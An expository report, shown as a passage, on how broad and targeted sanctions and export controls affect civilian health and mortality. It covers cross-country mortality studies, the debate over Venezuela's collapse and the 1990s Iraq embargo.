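# Humanitarian effects of broad and targeted export restrictions on advanced technology

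## What broad and targeted restrictions are, and how they reach civilians

Export restrictions are government rules that limit what firms and residents may sell, send or provide to other countries. Governments use them to weaken an opponent's army, to keep a technology from certain users, or to press another state to change its policy. Their humanitarian effects are the changes they cause in civilians' health, income, food, water and medical care. The size of those effects depends partly on how broad the restriction is, which is hard to define.

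### Sanctions and export controls

Sanctions are restrictions on ordinary trade and finance that one or more states use to try to change another state's conduct. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pinna Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023), a review sponsored by the World Health Organization, includes import and export bans, withheld investment or aid, confiscated assets and travel bans on listed persons. Comprehensive sanctions cover nearly all trade and finance with a country, apart from listed exceptions. Stony Brook University's *Embargo and Sanction Programs Overview* calls this an embargo and uses "sanction" only for a ban on certain exports or activities. Sanctions are unilateral when one state or bloc imposes them without a United Nations mandate.

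An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Many of the listed items are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarises the European Union's list, which includes nuclear materials, electronics, computers, telecommunications and aerospace. Exporters also need a licence for an unlisted dual-use item if the buyer intends it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Other trade is mostly unrestricted. In the United States, according to *Re-evaluating the Conceptual Framework of Health System Resilience*, goods that are subject to the export rules but not on the control list typically need no licence.

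Michel (2023), in *EU strategic trade controls and sanctions*, distinguishes sanctions from export controls by purpose and duration. Sanctions put pressure on a state, often regardless of what the buyer would do with the goods, and in principle they end when the target complies. Export controls are based on how the goods might be used, and governments set them up to last. The end point of sanctions is less clear in practice than in law, because some of their goals give no obvious point at which to lift them. Schaar (2021), in *The Burden of the Unintended*, a report for the Swedish Red Cross, lists eight goals from the research literature, including two of this kind, punishment and signalling to a public at home.

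Export controls and sanctions also overlap, and Michel himself finds more similarities than differences between them. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About U.S. Export Controls and Economic Sanctions* (2025) points out that an unlicensed sale of American goods to Iran can violate both sets of rules at once. In May 2022 the European Union responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine partly through its export control law, removing Russia from the destinations eligible for simplified licensing.

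### Three dimensions of breadth

A targeted restriction applies only to named persons or firms, listed goods or services, or uses above a set size. Governments turned to targeted sanctions after the embargo on Iraq in the 1990s, hoping to spare civilians. But this definition combines two separate questions and omits a third.

Restrictions differ in whom they cover, what they cover, and how far enforcement reaches beyond the first sale. They may target a whole country, a firm or a single person, and may apply to all goods, to listed items, or only to items above some threshold of power or size. According to SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, European controls extend to re-export (sending goods on to a further country), brokering (arranging a sale between foreign parties) and transit. Secondary sanctions reach further, since a foreign company that deals with a sanctioned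 party can lose its business in the sanctioning state, its access to that state's financial markets, or the use of its currency, according to *Secondary sanctions, civil and criminal penalties for circumvention of sanctions regimes*, Douhan's (2022) report as UN special rapporteur on unilateral coercive measures.

A rule can be narrow on one dimension and broad on another. Suppose country A bans the sale of one model of pump controller to one named firm in country B. The firm maintains the water pumps in most of B's towns. A also threatens to deny access to its currency to any foreign bank that handles the firm's money. Foreign banks close the firm's accounts, so it can no longer buy even rubber seals, which A never restricted.

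This may explain some of the disagreement over whether targeting protects civilians. Lundqvist and Hultman (2022), in *Civilian Wellbeing and Humanitarian Access in the Context of Targeted Sanctions*, find the literature divided and suspect that one reason is the many ways researchers have classified sanctions. One of the more hopeful results they cite is a 2013 study by Allen and Lektzian, in which major economic sanctions had severe health effects and minor ones did not. In Syria, however, targeted measures accumulated until observers compared them, taken together, to a comprehensive embargo. Schaar concludes that targeted sanctions often hurt civilians about as much as broad ones and suggests that cautious banks and suppliers are the cause, though he grants that the reason is "less clear". Researchers cannot yet settle the question with the available data. Pinna Pintor and colleagues found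 no systematic measurement of exemptions or enforcement, so quantitative studies rely on proxies such as estimated economic loss.

### Seven channels

Restrictions reach civilians by at least seven channels, some of which act within days and some over years.

**Lost export earnings and public revenue.** When foreign buyers stop buying, exporters lay off workers and the state loses taxes and royalties. The currency falls, imports cost more, and ministries cut spending on clinics and water just as households have less money to make up for the cuts. Pinna Pintor and colleagues say this happens when the shock is large enough and closely enough connected to the rest of the economy, firms cannot find other trade routes, and the government cannot or will not cushion the slump. *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health* (Yazdi-Feyzabadi, Zolfagharnasab and colleagues, 2024) reports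 that the end of mango exports put many poor people out of work in Haiti in the early 1990s. *Assessment of the Effects of Economic Sanctions on Iranians' Right to Health* (Kokabisaghi, 2018) reports that Cuba lacked the currency to buy medicines and equipment on the world market.

A measure against one sector can do the same locally. After the United States acted against guerrilla-controlled mining in Congo, mining incomes appear to have fallen and infant deaths to have risen, according to estimates in a 2016 study by Parker and colleagues. Layoffs can begin within weeks, while the effects of a smaller health budget take a year or more to show. A ban on selling technology *to* a country can harm civilians this way only indirectly, if the country's exporters depend on the technology.

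**Missing essential goods and spare parts.** A shortage of a single input can harm civilians. When a laboratory runs out of a reagent or a water plant runs out of chlorine, the price of what remains goes up, and people queue, go without, or use cheaper substitutes that work less well. A review by Yazdi-Feyzabadi and colleagues reports that the share of Cubans whose water systems used chlorine fell from 98% in 1988 to 26% in 1994, but Cuba's trade with the Soviet Union also collapsed in those years, and the review did not grade its studies for quality. Price data give firmer evidence. Import prices of medicines jumped during the 2015 blockade of the border between Nepal and India, at an estimated extra cost of $22.3 million. In Niger, *Effect of economic sanctions on the quality of hospital management* links sanctions with interrupted therapeutic supplies and more deaths among severely malnourished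 children, but only as a correlation.

Dual-use rules alone can create such gaps. Pinna Pintor and colleagues cite a refusal to let Cuba buy spare parts for breast X-ray equipment, for the stated reason of possible "medical terrorism". How soon a gap affects patients depends on what the hospital already has. A hospital with two weeks' supply of a drug runs out in two weeks, whereas a scanner without spare parts may run for years before it fails.

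**Blocked payments and overcompliance.** Most sanctions contain a humanitarian exemption, a provision that allows food, medicine, aid or similar transactions that the sanctions would otherwise block. Lundqvist and Hultman use the term only where no permit is needed, and Schaar only where one is, but this report uses it for both. An exempt sale can still fail. The supplier has to show that the goods qualify, and the bank has to check the buyer, the shipper and the end user. The bank earns only a small fee for this and risks a large fine. If it declines the payment, the supplier isn't paid and doesn't ship the medicine.

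Overcompliance occurs when banks or suppliers refuse transactions that the law allows, out of caution or to save money. Douhan's later Guiding Principles, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Balancing Sanctions and Human Rights* (2025), also stress the wish to avoid penalties for inadvertent violations. Douhan observes that any manufacturer, exporter, bank or carrier involved in an exempt shipment can stop it by refusing to take part. She cites Novo Banco, a Portuguese bank that reportedly declined to process Venezuelan payments for medicines.

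Her account needs some care because she doubts that unilateral sanctions are legal, and the governments that answered her call for evidence were Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Syria and Zimbabwe. But Pinna Pintor and colleagues describe the same mechanism from separate field reports, so the evidence that it exists is fairly strong, though nobody has measured its size well. Banks can act within days, or even before a sanction takes effect, and can stay away after it ends.

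**Obstructed aid work.** Relief organisations need to import supplies, pay local staff and deal with whoever runs the clinics, and sanctions can interfere with all three. Slow permits cause harm over months, while bank delays in transferring wages cause harm within days. A ban on contact with officials keeps organisations out of public hospitals. Some organisations lack the specialist staff to handle overlapping UN, European and national procedures and, according to Schaar, stay out of the country altogether.

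The design of the exemption matters, but it doesn't remove every obstacle to relief. Lundqvist and Hultman compared three countries and found that aid groups in Syria struggled with permits, while government interference was among the main obstacles in Sudan. Somalia had the strongest exemption of the three, but armed groups still obstructed relief. Both Red Cross reports predate UN Security Council Resolution 2664 of December 2022, which introduced a standing humanitarian exemption from UN asset freezes.

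Export restrictions can cut off services that civilians already use. When a provider closes an account, whatever depends on it (patient records, payments, a school's lessons) can stop working the same day, whereas a machine keeps working after its maker stops selling to the country. Withholding software updates does damage more slowly, as faults and security holes accumulate.

Computing is increasingly a service of this kind. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. A cloud service rents out processing, storage or software over a network, so customers pay for use without owning the machines. Remote access means using chips in another party's data centre over a network. Restricting chip shipments therefore does not by itself stop foreign customers from using the chips. A rule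 on remote access can cut off even customers who never imported anything. Evidence that losing access to computing services harms health is limited. Yazdi-Feyzabadi and colleagues list lost access to software, updates and websites among the effects of sanctions, but they classed only three of their 59 articles under research and health information systems.

Restrictions can harm civilians through **forgone benefits**, the gains they would have had from technology they never receive. A hospital that cannot get a better scanner, or a refinery that cannot get a cleaner process, keeps using what it has. Nothing visibly breaks, but over the years people end up sicker or poorer than they would have been with the technology. Schaar relays an argument by the environmental scientist Kaveh Madani that Iran, short of cleaner foreign technology, fell back on cheaper and dirtier methods, which led to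 lower fuel standards and more particulate pollution. Madani's account is plausible but does not quantify the effect on health. However, a statistical study in Yazdi-Feyzabadi and colleagues' review found that sanctions first improved Iran's environment and harmed it only in the long term.

The restricted state may retaliate by withholding minerals, fuel or grain, harming civilians in the sanctioning countries or in third countries. Retaliation may also hurt its own people. In August 2014 Russia responded to Western sanctions by banning many Western foods, and Russian shoppers paid more. Such bans can take effect within days, though developing new suppliers may take years.

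Governments under pressure may also repress opponents at home. Most studies that Schaar reviews find that human rights worsen under sanctions. But Lundqvist and Hultman report that when Gutmann and colleagues (2019) accounted for the tendency of sanctions to fall on governments that were already abusive, only political rights clearly deteriorated.

### Measuring harm

Harm through every channel is hard to measure because a country under sanctions has often just been through a war or a coup. A comparison with the year before may therefore attribute to the restriction damage that was already under way. Researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction, and the harm is the difference between that estimate and what did happen. At one Haitian health facility, child mortality was higher both before and during the sanctions than after them, a pattern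 that political violence could explain as well as trade restrictions could. Of the 185 sources that Pinna Pintor and colleagues reviewed, 31 estimated impact, and only one used quasi-experimental methods, which look for a comparison group that chance or circumstance has left unaffected.

Studies can also understate harm. Lundqvist and Hultman saw no direct worsening of Sudan's overall humanitarian figures when UN sanctions began, during a brutal war, and think large inflows of aid are the likely reason. The sanctions may still have done real harm that donors paid to offset. For chips or a cloud account, the counterfactual also has to include what the customer would have done with them and what substitute the customer could have obtained.

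The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Infant mortality in Cuba and Haiti kept falling under sanctions, helped by food supplements and the promotion of breastfeeding, but undernutrition and deaths among older children rose. A study of infants alone would have missed these harms. Poverty, access to care and deaths can also change at different times. A family that sells its livestock to buy an imported drug becomes poorer but keeps its access to care, and no death is recorded. If pharmacies then run out of the drug, access falls at once, but deaths may follow months later, or not at all if a substitute works.

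## What cross-country studies say about sanctions and mortality

Findings from one sanctioned country may not hold elsewhere. Cross-country studies compare sanctioned and unsanctioned countries over several decades. They have many cases to draw on, because the share of countries under American, European or UN sanctions rose from under 4% in the early 1960s to 27%, according to *The Human Consequences of Economic Sanctions* (2023), a review by the economist Francisco Rodríguez.

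Rodríguez (2026), in *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis*, counts 53 peer-reviewed studies that estimate how sanctions affect living conditions. Of these, 52 found an adverse effect and one found an ambiguous effect. The count doesn't measure the size of the harm, and journals publish null results less readily than results that show an effect. Many of the studies also had no good way to separate the effects of sanctions from those of the crises that provoke them, a weakness the WHO-sponsored review also found.

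### How the largest study works

Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, compare 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. For each of seven age groups they estimate the equation

log mortality = γ × sanctions + β × controls + country effect + year effect + error

"Sanctions" equals 1 in years when the United States, the European Union or the UN had sanctions on the country, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient γ is therefore the estimated effect of sanctions, measured in log points (hundredths of a natural-log unit). For small changes, one log point is about 1%.

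The country fixed effect accounts for whatever stays the same in a country, such as its geography, and the year fixed effect accounts for whatever changes everywhere at once, such as a new vaccine. The controls are income per head, the share of dependents, the rural population, girls' schooling, democracy and war. The equation then estimates how far a country's mortality departs from its usual level, relative to the world trend, while sanctions are in force. Because income is one of the controls, γ may leave out some of the harm that sanctions do by making people poorer.

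Sanctioned countries are often poor, autocratic or at war, so the average unsanctioned country is a bad comparison. Entropy balancing deals with this by weighting the unsanctioned observations so that their averages for income, conflict and other measured traits match those of the sanctioned group. *Sanctioned to Death?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2021) applies this method to life expectancy. Before any adjustment, men's life expectancy was 14.7 years lower in countries under UN sanctions than in countries under none. After balancing, the estimated loss due to the sanctions was 1.2 years. The method can balance only measured traits, so if a government is ruining its hospitals in ways that no dataset records, the damage may still look like an effect of sanctions.

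With these weights, Rodríguez and colleagues find that sanctions raise mortality among children under five by 8.4 log points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 13.0), or about 8.8%. If 50 of every 1,000 children would otherwise die before age five, this means four or five more deaths per 1,000. For people aged 60 to 80, the increase is 2.4 log points.

Mortality might already have been rising when the sanctions began. An event study checked for this by estimating the effect separately for the three years before sanctions and for successive periods afterwards. Under economic sanctions, infant mortality was 5.9 log points higher in the first three years, 8.3 in years four to six, and 10.0 from year seven on. The estimate for the years before sanctions was not distinguishable from zero. This is fairly good evidence against a pre-existing rise, but it cannot rule out that a coup or a debt default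 in the same year as the sanctions caused the increase. The growth over time is less certain than the harm itself, because the intervals for the first and last periods (1.6 to 10.2 and 3.2 to 16.9) overlap heavily.

Their last main method uses instruments, which are variables that make sanctions more or less likely but affect mortality only through sanctions. They use the distance between a country's voting record in the UN General Assembly and the records of the United States and several European states, since governments rarely sanction their allies. Sanctions predicted from this distance are still associated with higher infant mortality, but the estimates are much larger. For economic sanctions, the increase is 49.7 log points, or 64%, compared with 7.4 log points in the balanced regression.

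One possible reason is that the instrument captures only sanctions that depend on foreign policy distance, which may be unusually harsh. Another is that distance from Washington affects health in some other way. Rodríguez and colleagues see no obvious channel for this, and most of their ordinary estimates hold up when they control for trade and macroeconomic policy. However, foreign aid could be such a channel. Gibson and colleagues, whose study Stanford Global Health (2025) summarises, found that aid sanctions lasting five years or more can cancel 64% of a poor country's progress against maternal mortality, 29% of its progress against infant mortality and 26% of its progress against mortality in children under five. Rodríguez and colleagues do not count aid suspensions as sanctions. If a country's foreign policy moves away from that of the United States and it loses aid, the instrumented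 estimates may therefore count the resulting deaths as effects of sanctions. This makes the instruments better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### From percentages to death totals

In the 2025 study's best-known result, unilateral sanctions caused 564,258 deaths a year in 2012–21 (367,838 to 760,677), or 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries. For comparison, battles killed about 106,000 people a year over roughly the same period, and some estimates of all war deaths, including civilians, are around half a million a year.

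Rodríguez and colleagues estimated these deaths rather than counting them individually. They took the number of deaths in each sanctioned country, used γ to estimate how many people in each age group would have died without sanctions, and added up the differences. The range around the total reflects the statistical uncertainty in γ, but not the possibility that γ partly measures something other than sanctions.

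Higher totals also circulate, mostly because people mix up categories. The study gives three annual death totals: 564,258 for unilateral sanctions, 628,860 for economic sanctions, and 776,610 for sanctions of any kind by the United States, the European Union or the UN. These categories overlap, so adding the totals would count the same deaths up to three times. An American trade embargo without a UN mandate, for example, belongs to all three.

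La Jornada's *Venezuela* (2026), a newspaper article, attributes about 38 million deaths between 1970 and 2021 to "unilateral economic sanctions" by the United States and the European Union, 800,000 of them in the last year. The main text of the study does not give this total. It averages about 730,000 deaths a year over 52 years, which is closer to the figure for all sanctions than to the one for unilateral sanctions. The newspaper probably took a total for all sanctions, including UN measures and arms embargoes, and described it as the total for unilateral economic sanctions.

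The calculation also treats all sanctions in a category alike. Suppose two countries have 50 million people each, with the same ages and death rates. One is under a unilateral embargo on nearly all trade, and the other is under a unilateral ban on arms sales. The method assigns both countries the same number of deaths. In Common Dreams, Weisbrot, one of the study's co-authors, attributes the 564,000 deaths to "broad unilateral sanctions", but the unilateral category also includes narrow ones.

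### Do narrower sanctions do less harm?

The study contains some evidence on breadth. Rodríguez and colleagues class restrictions on trade or finance as economic sanctions, and restrictions on arms sales, military assistance, travel and other matters as non-economic. They first tested each type of sanction alone, then ran nested models, which include two or more types in one equation so each estimate shows what one type adds when the others are held constant. The table gives their results for children under five, in log points, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

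| Type of sanction | Tested alone | Tested together with | Result when tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 7.5 (2.6 to 12.4) | Non-economic | 5.2 (0.5 to 9.9) |
| Non-economic | 8.4 (3.5 to 13.3) | Economic | 4.5 (−0.2 to 9.2) |
| Weapons | 8.0 (−0.4 to 16.4) | Non-weapons | 2.8 (−4.1 to 9.7) |
| Unilateral | 6.9 (3.0 to 10.8) | UN | 8.5 (4.2 to 12.8) |
| UN | 0.2 (−10.8 to 11.2) | Unilateral | 8.0 (−2.8 to 18.8) |

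When each type of sanction is tested alone, weapons bans seem to kill about as many children as trade restrictions. This is hard to believe as a direct effect. More likely, the test picks up harm from other sanctions, because governments often impose several kinds on the same country. When all the types are estimated together, the estimate for weapons sanctions drops to 2.8 log points and is no longer distinguishable from zero, while the estimate for other sanctions stays at 7.4. This is the study's best evidence that narrow measures do less harm, but the range for weapons sanctions extends to 9.7, so it does not show that they are harmless.

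The contrast between economic and non-economic sanctions is much weaker. The estimates of 5.2 and 4.5 log points are nearly the same, and only the first is statistically significant at the usual level. In a larger model with separate terms for each sanctioning power, unilateral American sanctions raised under-5 mortality by 8.2 log points, and whether American sanctions were economic made no detectable further difference. The two types may overlap too much to separate their effects. The study also includes a supplementary test of how comprehensive the sanctions were, but its main text does not report the result, and its death totals do not account for breadth.

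In the working-paper version of the life-expectancy study, Gutmann and colleagues compare sanctions more directly by grading them as mild, moderate or severe. They find no significant difference in lost life expectancy between mild UN sanctions, which limit arms and travel, and harsher ones. Under American sanctions, men lost slightly less life expectancy when the measures were moderate or severe than when they were mild, though the difference is only weakly significant. The paper also compares 46 country-years of targeted UN sanctions with 16 of untargeted ones. Men's loss was 0.37 years smaller under targeted sanctions, with a standard error of 0.48. With so few cases, the data are consistent both with targeting making no difference and with it preventing nearly all of the 1.4-year loss for men under untargeted sanctions.

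The severity grades may be part of the problem. "Mild" American sanctions include cuts in foreign aid, which Gibson and colleagues found to be deadly. Another reason, which Gutmann and colleagues suggest but do not test, may be that bans on military goods often cover dual-use items that hospitals need to run medical equipment. In their study, the estimated cost of the sanctions to the target's economy was a somewhat better guide to harm. For men under American sanctions, the loss of life expectancy grew with that cost, though the statistical significance was again weak.

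Allen and Lektzian (2013) found severe health effects only from major sanctions, and no significant effect on life expectancy. Their study is also inconclusive. Gutmann and colleagues object that it used military conflict as an instrument for sanctions, and that because conflict shortens lives directly, it cannot isolate the effect of sanctions.

None of these studies isolates technology controls, so this literature has no cross-country estimate of how a rule such as a limit on chip sales affects mortality. The closest category is again "mild" American sanctions, which covers 119 country-years and groups restrictions on the sale of products or technologies with withdrawn aid and bans on loans. The datasets also record sanctions but not ordinary export licensing.

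### The disagreement over UN sanctions

The two studies seem to contradict each other on which sanctions do the most damage. Gutmann and colleagues estimate that an episode of UN sanctions reduces life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 years for American sanctions. Rodríguez and colleagues find the strongest effects for American sanctions and no significant effect for UN sanctions.

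Each team has a plausible explanation for its result. Gutmann and colleagues reason that UN sanctions leave a country with fewer alternative trading partners. Rodríguez and colleagues reply, in effect, that the UN designs its sanctions under more public scrutiny and mostly tries to spare civilians, while the United States often aims at regime change and can extend its reach through the dollar and secondary sanctions. Both teams developed these explanations after seeing their estimates, so we cannot use the explanations to decide which result is right.

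The findings conflict less than they seem to, because "no significant effect" in the 2025 study reflects an imprecise estimate more than a small one. Tested alone, UN sanctions appear to add 0.2 log points to under-5 mortality. That comparison does not account for unilateral sanctions, so the countries without UN sanctions may include some under American ones. When unilateral sanctions are added to the same equation, the UN estimate rises to 8.0 log points, close to the 8.5 for unilateral sanctions but with a much wider range of uncertainty. The pattern does not hold for every age group, since the UN estimate for adults aged 15 to 60 is negative. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that their data are consistent with a substantial UN effect as well as with none.

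The choice of outcome may also account for part of the gap. One study measures percentage changes in death rates and the other measures years of life expectancy, which depends heavily on deaths in childhood. If sanctions raised under-5 mortality by 8.8% in two countries, they would add 13 deaths per 1,000 children in a country where 150 would otherwise have died, but fewer than two where 20 would have died. The first country would lose far more life expectancy. In the second study, men's life expectancy averaged 46 years under UN sanctions and 57 under American ones, so the same percentage increase in death rates would reduce life expectancy more under UN sanctions.

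Gutmann and colleagues cover 98 less developed and newly industrialised countries from 1977 to 2012, leaving out Iraq, Iran and North Korea. They include 12 years of data for Cuba but count none of them as sanctioned. Liberia, Sierra Leone, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which all went through civil wars, supply 68 of the 266 sanctioned country-years. The model controls for fighting in the current year, but a war can leave a country without clinics or nurses long after the fighting stops. The estimated effect of UN sanctions may therefore include some of the damage from earlier wars.

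Gutmann and colleagues partly addressed this worry with a placebo test on 100 country-years in which the UN or the United States threatened sanctions without imposing any. If sanctioned countries were simply in decline, threatened countries should decline too. Life expectancy did not fall significantly under threats, and the effect of UN sanctions was clearly larger than that of threats, which makes the UN estimate more credible. The effect of US sanctions was not clearly larger, so it remains uncertain how much of the US estimate comes from the sanctions themselves. The two studies give little basis for ranking UN and unilateral sanctions by the harm they do.

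### Venezuela and the choice of counterfactual

Averages across countries cannot show whether sanctions caused the collapse of a particular economy, such as Venezuela's, which lost about three-quarters of its output between 2013 and 2020. In August 2017 the United States barred the Venezuelan government and the state oil company from new borrowing on American markets, and in January 2019 it sanctioned the oil company. *Identifying Economic and Migration Effects of US Sanctions* (Morales-Arilla, Santos and Partipilo Cornielles, 2026) puts emigration since the collapse began at more than eight million people, over a quarter of the population.

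In a book also published in 2026, the same three economists argue that sanctions did not cause the collapse and may have raised welfare by pushing the government to lift price and currency controls. Rodríguez attributes about half of the collapse to sanctions, though he agrees that the recession of 2013–16 had other causes, mainly falling oil prices and earlier bad policy. He and the three economists disagree about what would have happened after that recession without sanctions.

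Santos and his co-authors use the trend before sanctions as their counterfactual. They calculate that 52% of the fall in Venezuela's GDP between 2013 and 2023 came before sanctions, and treat the rest as the most that sanctions could have caused. Rodríguez (2026), in *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse*, puts the share before sanctions at 35.6%. The two figures differ only because of how they classify 2017. Santos and his co-authors count it as before sanctions because financial restrictions take time to work, while Rodríguez counts it as under sanctions because banks and traders may have started to pull back before the restrictions began in August.

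Rodríguez adds that the economy shrank by an average of 6.7% a year in 2013–16 and 23.5% a year in 2017–20. But output had already fallen by 17.0% in 2016, before any economic sanctions, and it fell by 15.7% in 2017 and 19.7% in 2018. The sharpest falls, 27.7% in 2019 and 30.0% in 2020, came after the oil sanctions but also in the years of the great blackouts and the pandemic. Quarterly figures support his argument better, because the contraction was easing in the first half of 2017 and sped up from the third quarter.

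In their response, Santos and his co-authors extended the 2013–16 decline in growth rates in a straight line and argued that Venezuela did better under sanctions than this projection. Rodríguez calculated that, on the same projection, the growth rate would have fallen by another 5.7 percentage points every year and GDP would have been 98% lower by 2023, compared with an actual fall of 71%. Income per head would have been $107, compared with $265 in Burundi, the poorest country that year. He is right that this is not a credible counterfactual, because collapsing economies normally stop shrinking at some point.

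In his first reply, he treats Venezuelan income as a function of oil revenue, which is price times volume. The price of Venezuelan oil rose from $36 a barrel in 2017 to $79 in 2022, so his own counterfactual implies some recovery without sanctions. A steady rate of decline can hide the effect of sanctions. Suppose the oil price halves before sanctions and then recovers completely, while sanctions cut the volume sold by three-quarters. Revenue falls from 100 to 50 and then to 25, halving in both periods. But because the price ends where it started, the entire fall from 100 to 25 is due to sanctions. So if prices were rising after 2017, sanctions could account for more than the share of the collapse that came after that year.

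But the example assumes that sanctions caused the fall in volume, which the two sides dispute. Santos and his co-authors point to the blackouts of early 2019, which cut production sharply about a month after the oil sanctions. Rodríguez replies that the lost production did not return after the blackouts ended. They disagree about how much oil a badly run industry would have produced without sanctions, which national GDP figures cannot show.

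Morales-Arilla and colleagues compare municipalities within the country. They reason that if sanctions did their damage through oil, oil-producing municipalities should have suffered more than others. They report in the book that these areas saw no larger fall in activity and no larger rise in emigration. This is useful evidence against one channel, local job losses in the oil fields. It reveals little about the effect of lost export earnings, because a shortage of dollars for imports and public spending can hurt a town without oil just as much, and a comparison between regions can't detect harm that they share.

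Another of their tests concerns imports of essential goods. Rodríguez (2022) had argued that evidence of a significant improvement in these imports under sanctions disappeared once he corrected errors of method. Santos and his co-authors compare Venezuela with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries built to track it before sanctions, and find no extra drop in essential imports afterwards. However, the control does not track Venezuela well. They built it from five annual observations, and by Rodríguez's reading of their results, 94% of the gap between Venezuela and the control had opened before the sanctions. His objections seriously weaken the claim that sanctions were harmless, but they do not establish his own figure of about half.

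Declared interests on one side and inaccessible data on the other complicate the dispute. Rodríguez declares that he is an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela and directs a non-profit called Oil for Venezuela. Santos and his co-authors take their oil-field data from a firm they do not name, so other researchers cannot check it.

The evidence is thinner on deaths than on GDP. Weisbrot, in Common Dreams, puts the additional deaths in Venezuela at more than 100,000 for 2015–20, but that period starts more than two years before the first economic sanctions. Santos and his co-authors say that infant mortality stabilised in 2017–18. Rodríguez points out that one of the two series they use shows large increases in those years, and that the other, from the UN's child mortality group, is flat from 2016 to 2020 only because the government stopped reporting.

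The same weakness affects his own cross-country work, which uses the same UN group's death rates for young children. When a government under sanctions stops publishing health data, the estimates for that country depend on modelling. A flat series could then hide a real rise or fall in child deaths.

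## Iraq, 1990–2003: a full embargo and its review of dual-use technology

Iraq's child mortality figures raise the opposite problem to Venezuela's. Saddam Hussein's government had a reason to overstate child deaths because it wanted the UN to lift the embargo, and it supplied interviewers for two of the surveys that counted them. The embargo also required Iraq to submit each contract for civilian technology to a UN committee, so the case is relevant to narrow controls as well as broad ones.

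### How the embargo worked

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 661 on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It banned nearly all trade with Iraq, with exceptions for medicine, food and other humanitarian goods. These exceptions helped little, because Iraq paid for its imports with oil and could no longer sell it. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) reports that the country had imported about 70% of its food. The government quickly began to ration food.

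In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in a six-week war and bombed much of its infrastructure. Richard Garfield, a professor of nursing who studied the embargo's effects on health, gives figures in MERIP, a magazine on the Middle East. Iraq could generate 9,295 megawatts of electricity in 1990, 2,300 after the war, and 4,400 in 1998. Water systems need power, and frequent power cuts sent water backwards through the pipes, which wore them out. Iraq reported 18 broken water pipes in 1985–90 and 1,800 in the next six years. By 1996 the water pumped per person in Baghdad had fallen from 330 to 218 litres a day, and in the rural centre and south from 180 to 91. Because the embargo kept Iraq from getting the money and parts to repair what the bombing broke, no one can neatly divide the damage between the two.

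In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell $1.6 billion of oil every six months to pay for food and medicine. Iraq refused, objecting to the low limit and the loss of sovereignty. The Council offered a larger version in Resolution 986 of April 1995, which Iraq did not accept until May 1996. Oil exports resumed that December. Under this Oil-for-Food programme, described in *Iraq* (Katzman, 2003), a report for the United States Congress, buyers paid into a UN-controlled account in New York. From late 2000, 59% of the money bought goods for the areas under Baghdad's control and 13% for the three Kurdish provinces in the north, which had governed themselves since 1992. Another 25% compensated victims of the invasion, and the rest covered UN costs. The Council abolished the limit on oil sales in December 1999, and by February 2003 the programme had raised over $63 billion.

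Medical care improved quickly after supplies arrived in May 1997. Garfield reports that within a year hospitals were taking four times as many X-rays and outpatient visits had risen by 46%. By late 2002 the ration provided about 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly 90% of the UN's target, and 60% of families relied on it entirely. Power and water recovered more slowly. A ministry can hand out imported flour within weeks, but a power station needs turbines, switches and controls, and the sanctions committee often objected to importing them.

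### The dispute over child deaths

The best-known claim about the embargo is that it killed half a million children. It rests on surveys in which interviewers asked mothers when each of their children was born and whether and when any had died. Demographers use the answers to calculate under-5 mortality, given here as deaths per 1,000 live births. Because mothers give dates, demographers can use a 2011 survey to estimate mortality in 1991.

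| Survey | Who did the interviews | Before sanctions | Under sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Study Team, 1991 | Research team | 43 (1985–90) | 128 (January–August 1991) |
| Baghdad survey, 1995 | Iraqi government staff, for a UN agency | 33 | 245 |
| Unicef, 1999, centre and south | Iraqi government health staff | 56 (1984–89) | 131 (1994–99) |
| Unicef, 1999, Kurdish north | Staff under Unicef's direct supervision | 80 (1984–89) | 72 (1994–99) |
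| Surveys of 2004, 2006 and 2011 | Iraqi ministries with UN agencies | Slightly lower than in 1991 | About 40 (1995–2000) |

The International Study Team estimated that 46,900 more children than usual died in the first eight months of 1991. Those months included the bombing, two uprisings and mass flight, so the figure mostly reflects war. The increase was largest in the Kurdish north. The team had no date for many of the deaths.

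In 1995 interviewers returned to some of the same households in Baghdad for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Mortality appeared to have risen more than sevenfold, and the researchers extrapolated from this small sample to 567,000 child deaths. In May 1996 Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, was asked on television about half a million dead children and said that "the price is worth it", as Drezner (2011) recounts in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart*. One of the researchers went back to Baghdad in 1996 and 1997 with international supervisors and Jordanian interviewers. Many mothers did not confirm the deaths they had supposedly reported, and some of those recorded as child deaths turned out to be miscarriages or stillbirths, but few people noticed the correction.

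Unicef's 1999 survey was far better designed. It covered about 24,000 households in the centre and south and 14,000 in the north, and a panel of outside experts found no problems with it. Annual estimates for the centre and south showed mortality rising from 59 in 1990 to 116 in 1991 and 142 by 1998. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died in 1991–98 if mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. This figure is separate from the Baghdad half-million and was calculated differently. Blacker, Jones and Ali used the same survey in *Annual mortality rates and excess deaths of children under five in Iraq* (2003), and later summarised their findings as between 400,000 and 500,000 additional deaths caused by the 1991 war and the sanctions together.

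Unicef found that mortality had declined in northern Iraq, which was under the same embargo. Some observers concluded that Baghdad was mishandling Oil-for-Food. MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999) reports that Unicef rejected this explanation because the programme was only two and a half years old and could hardly have changed a five-year average.

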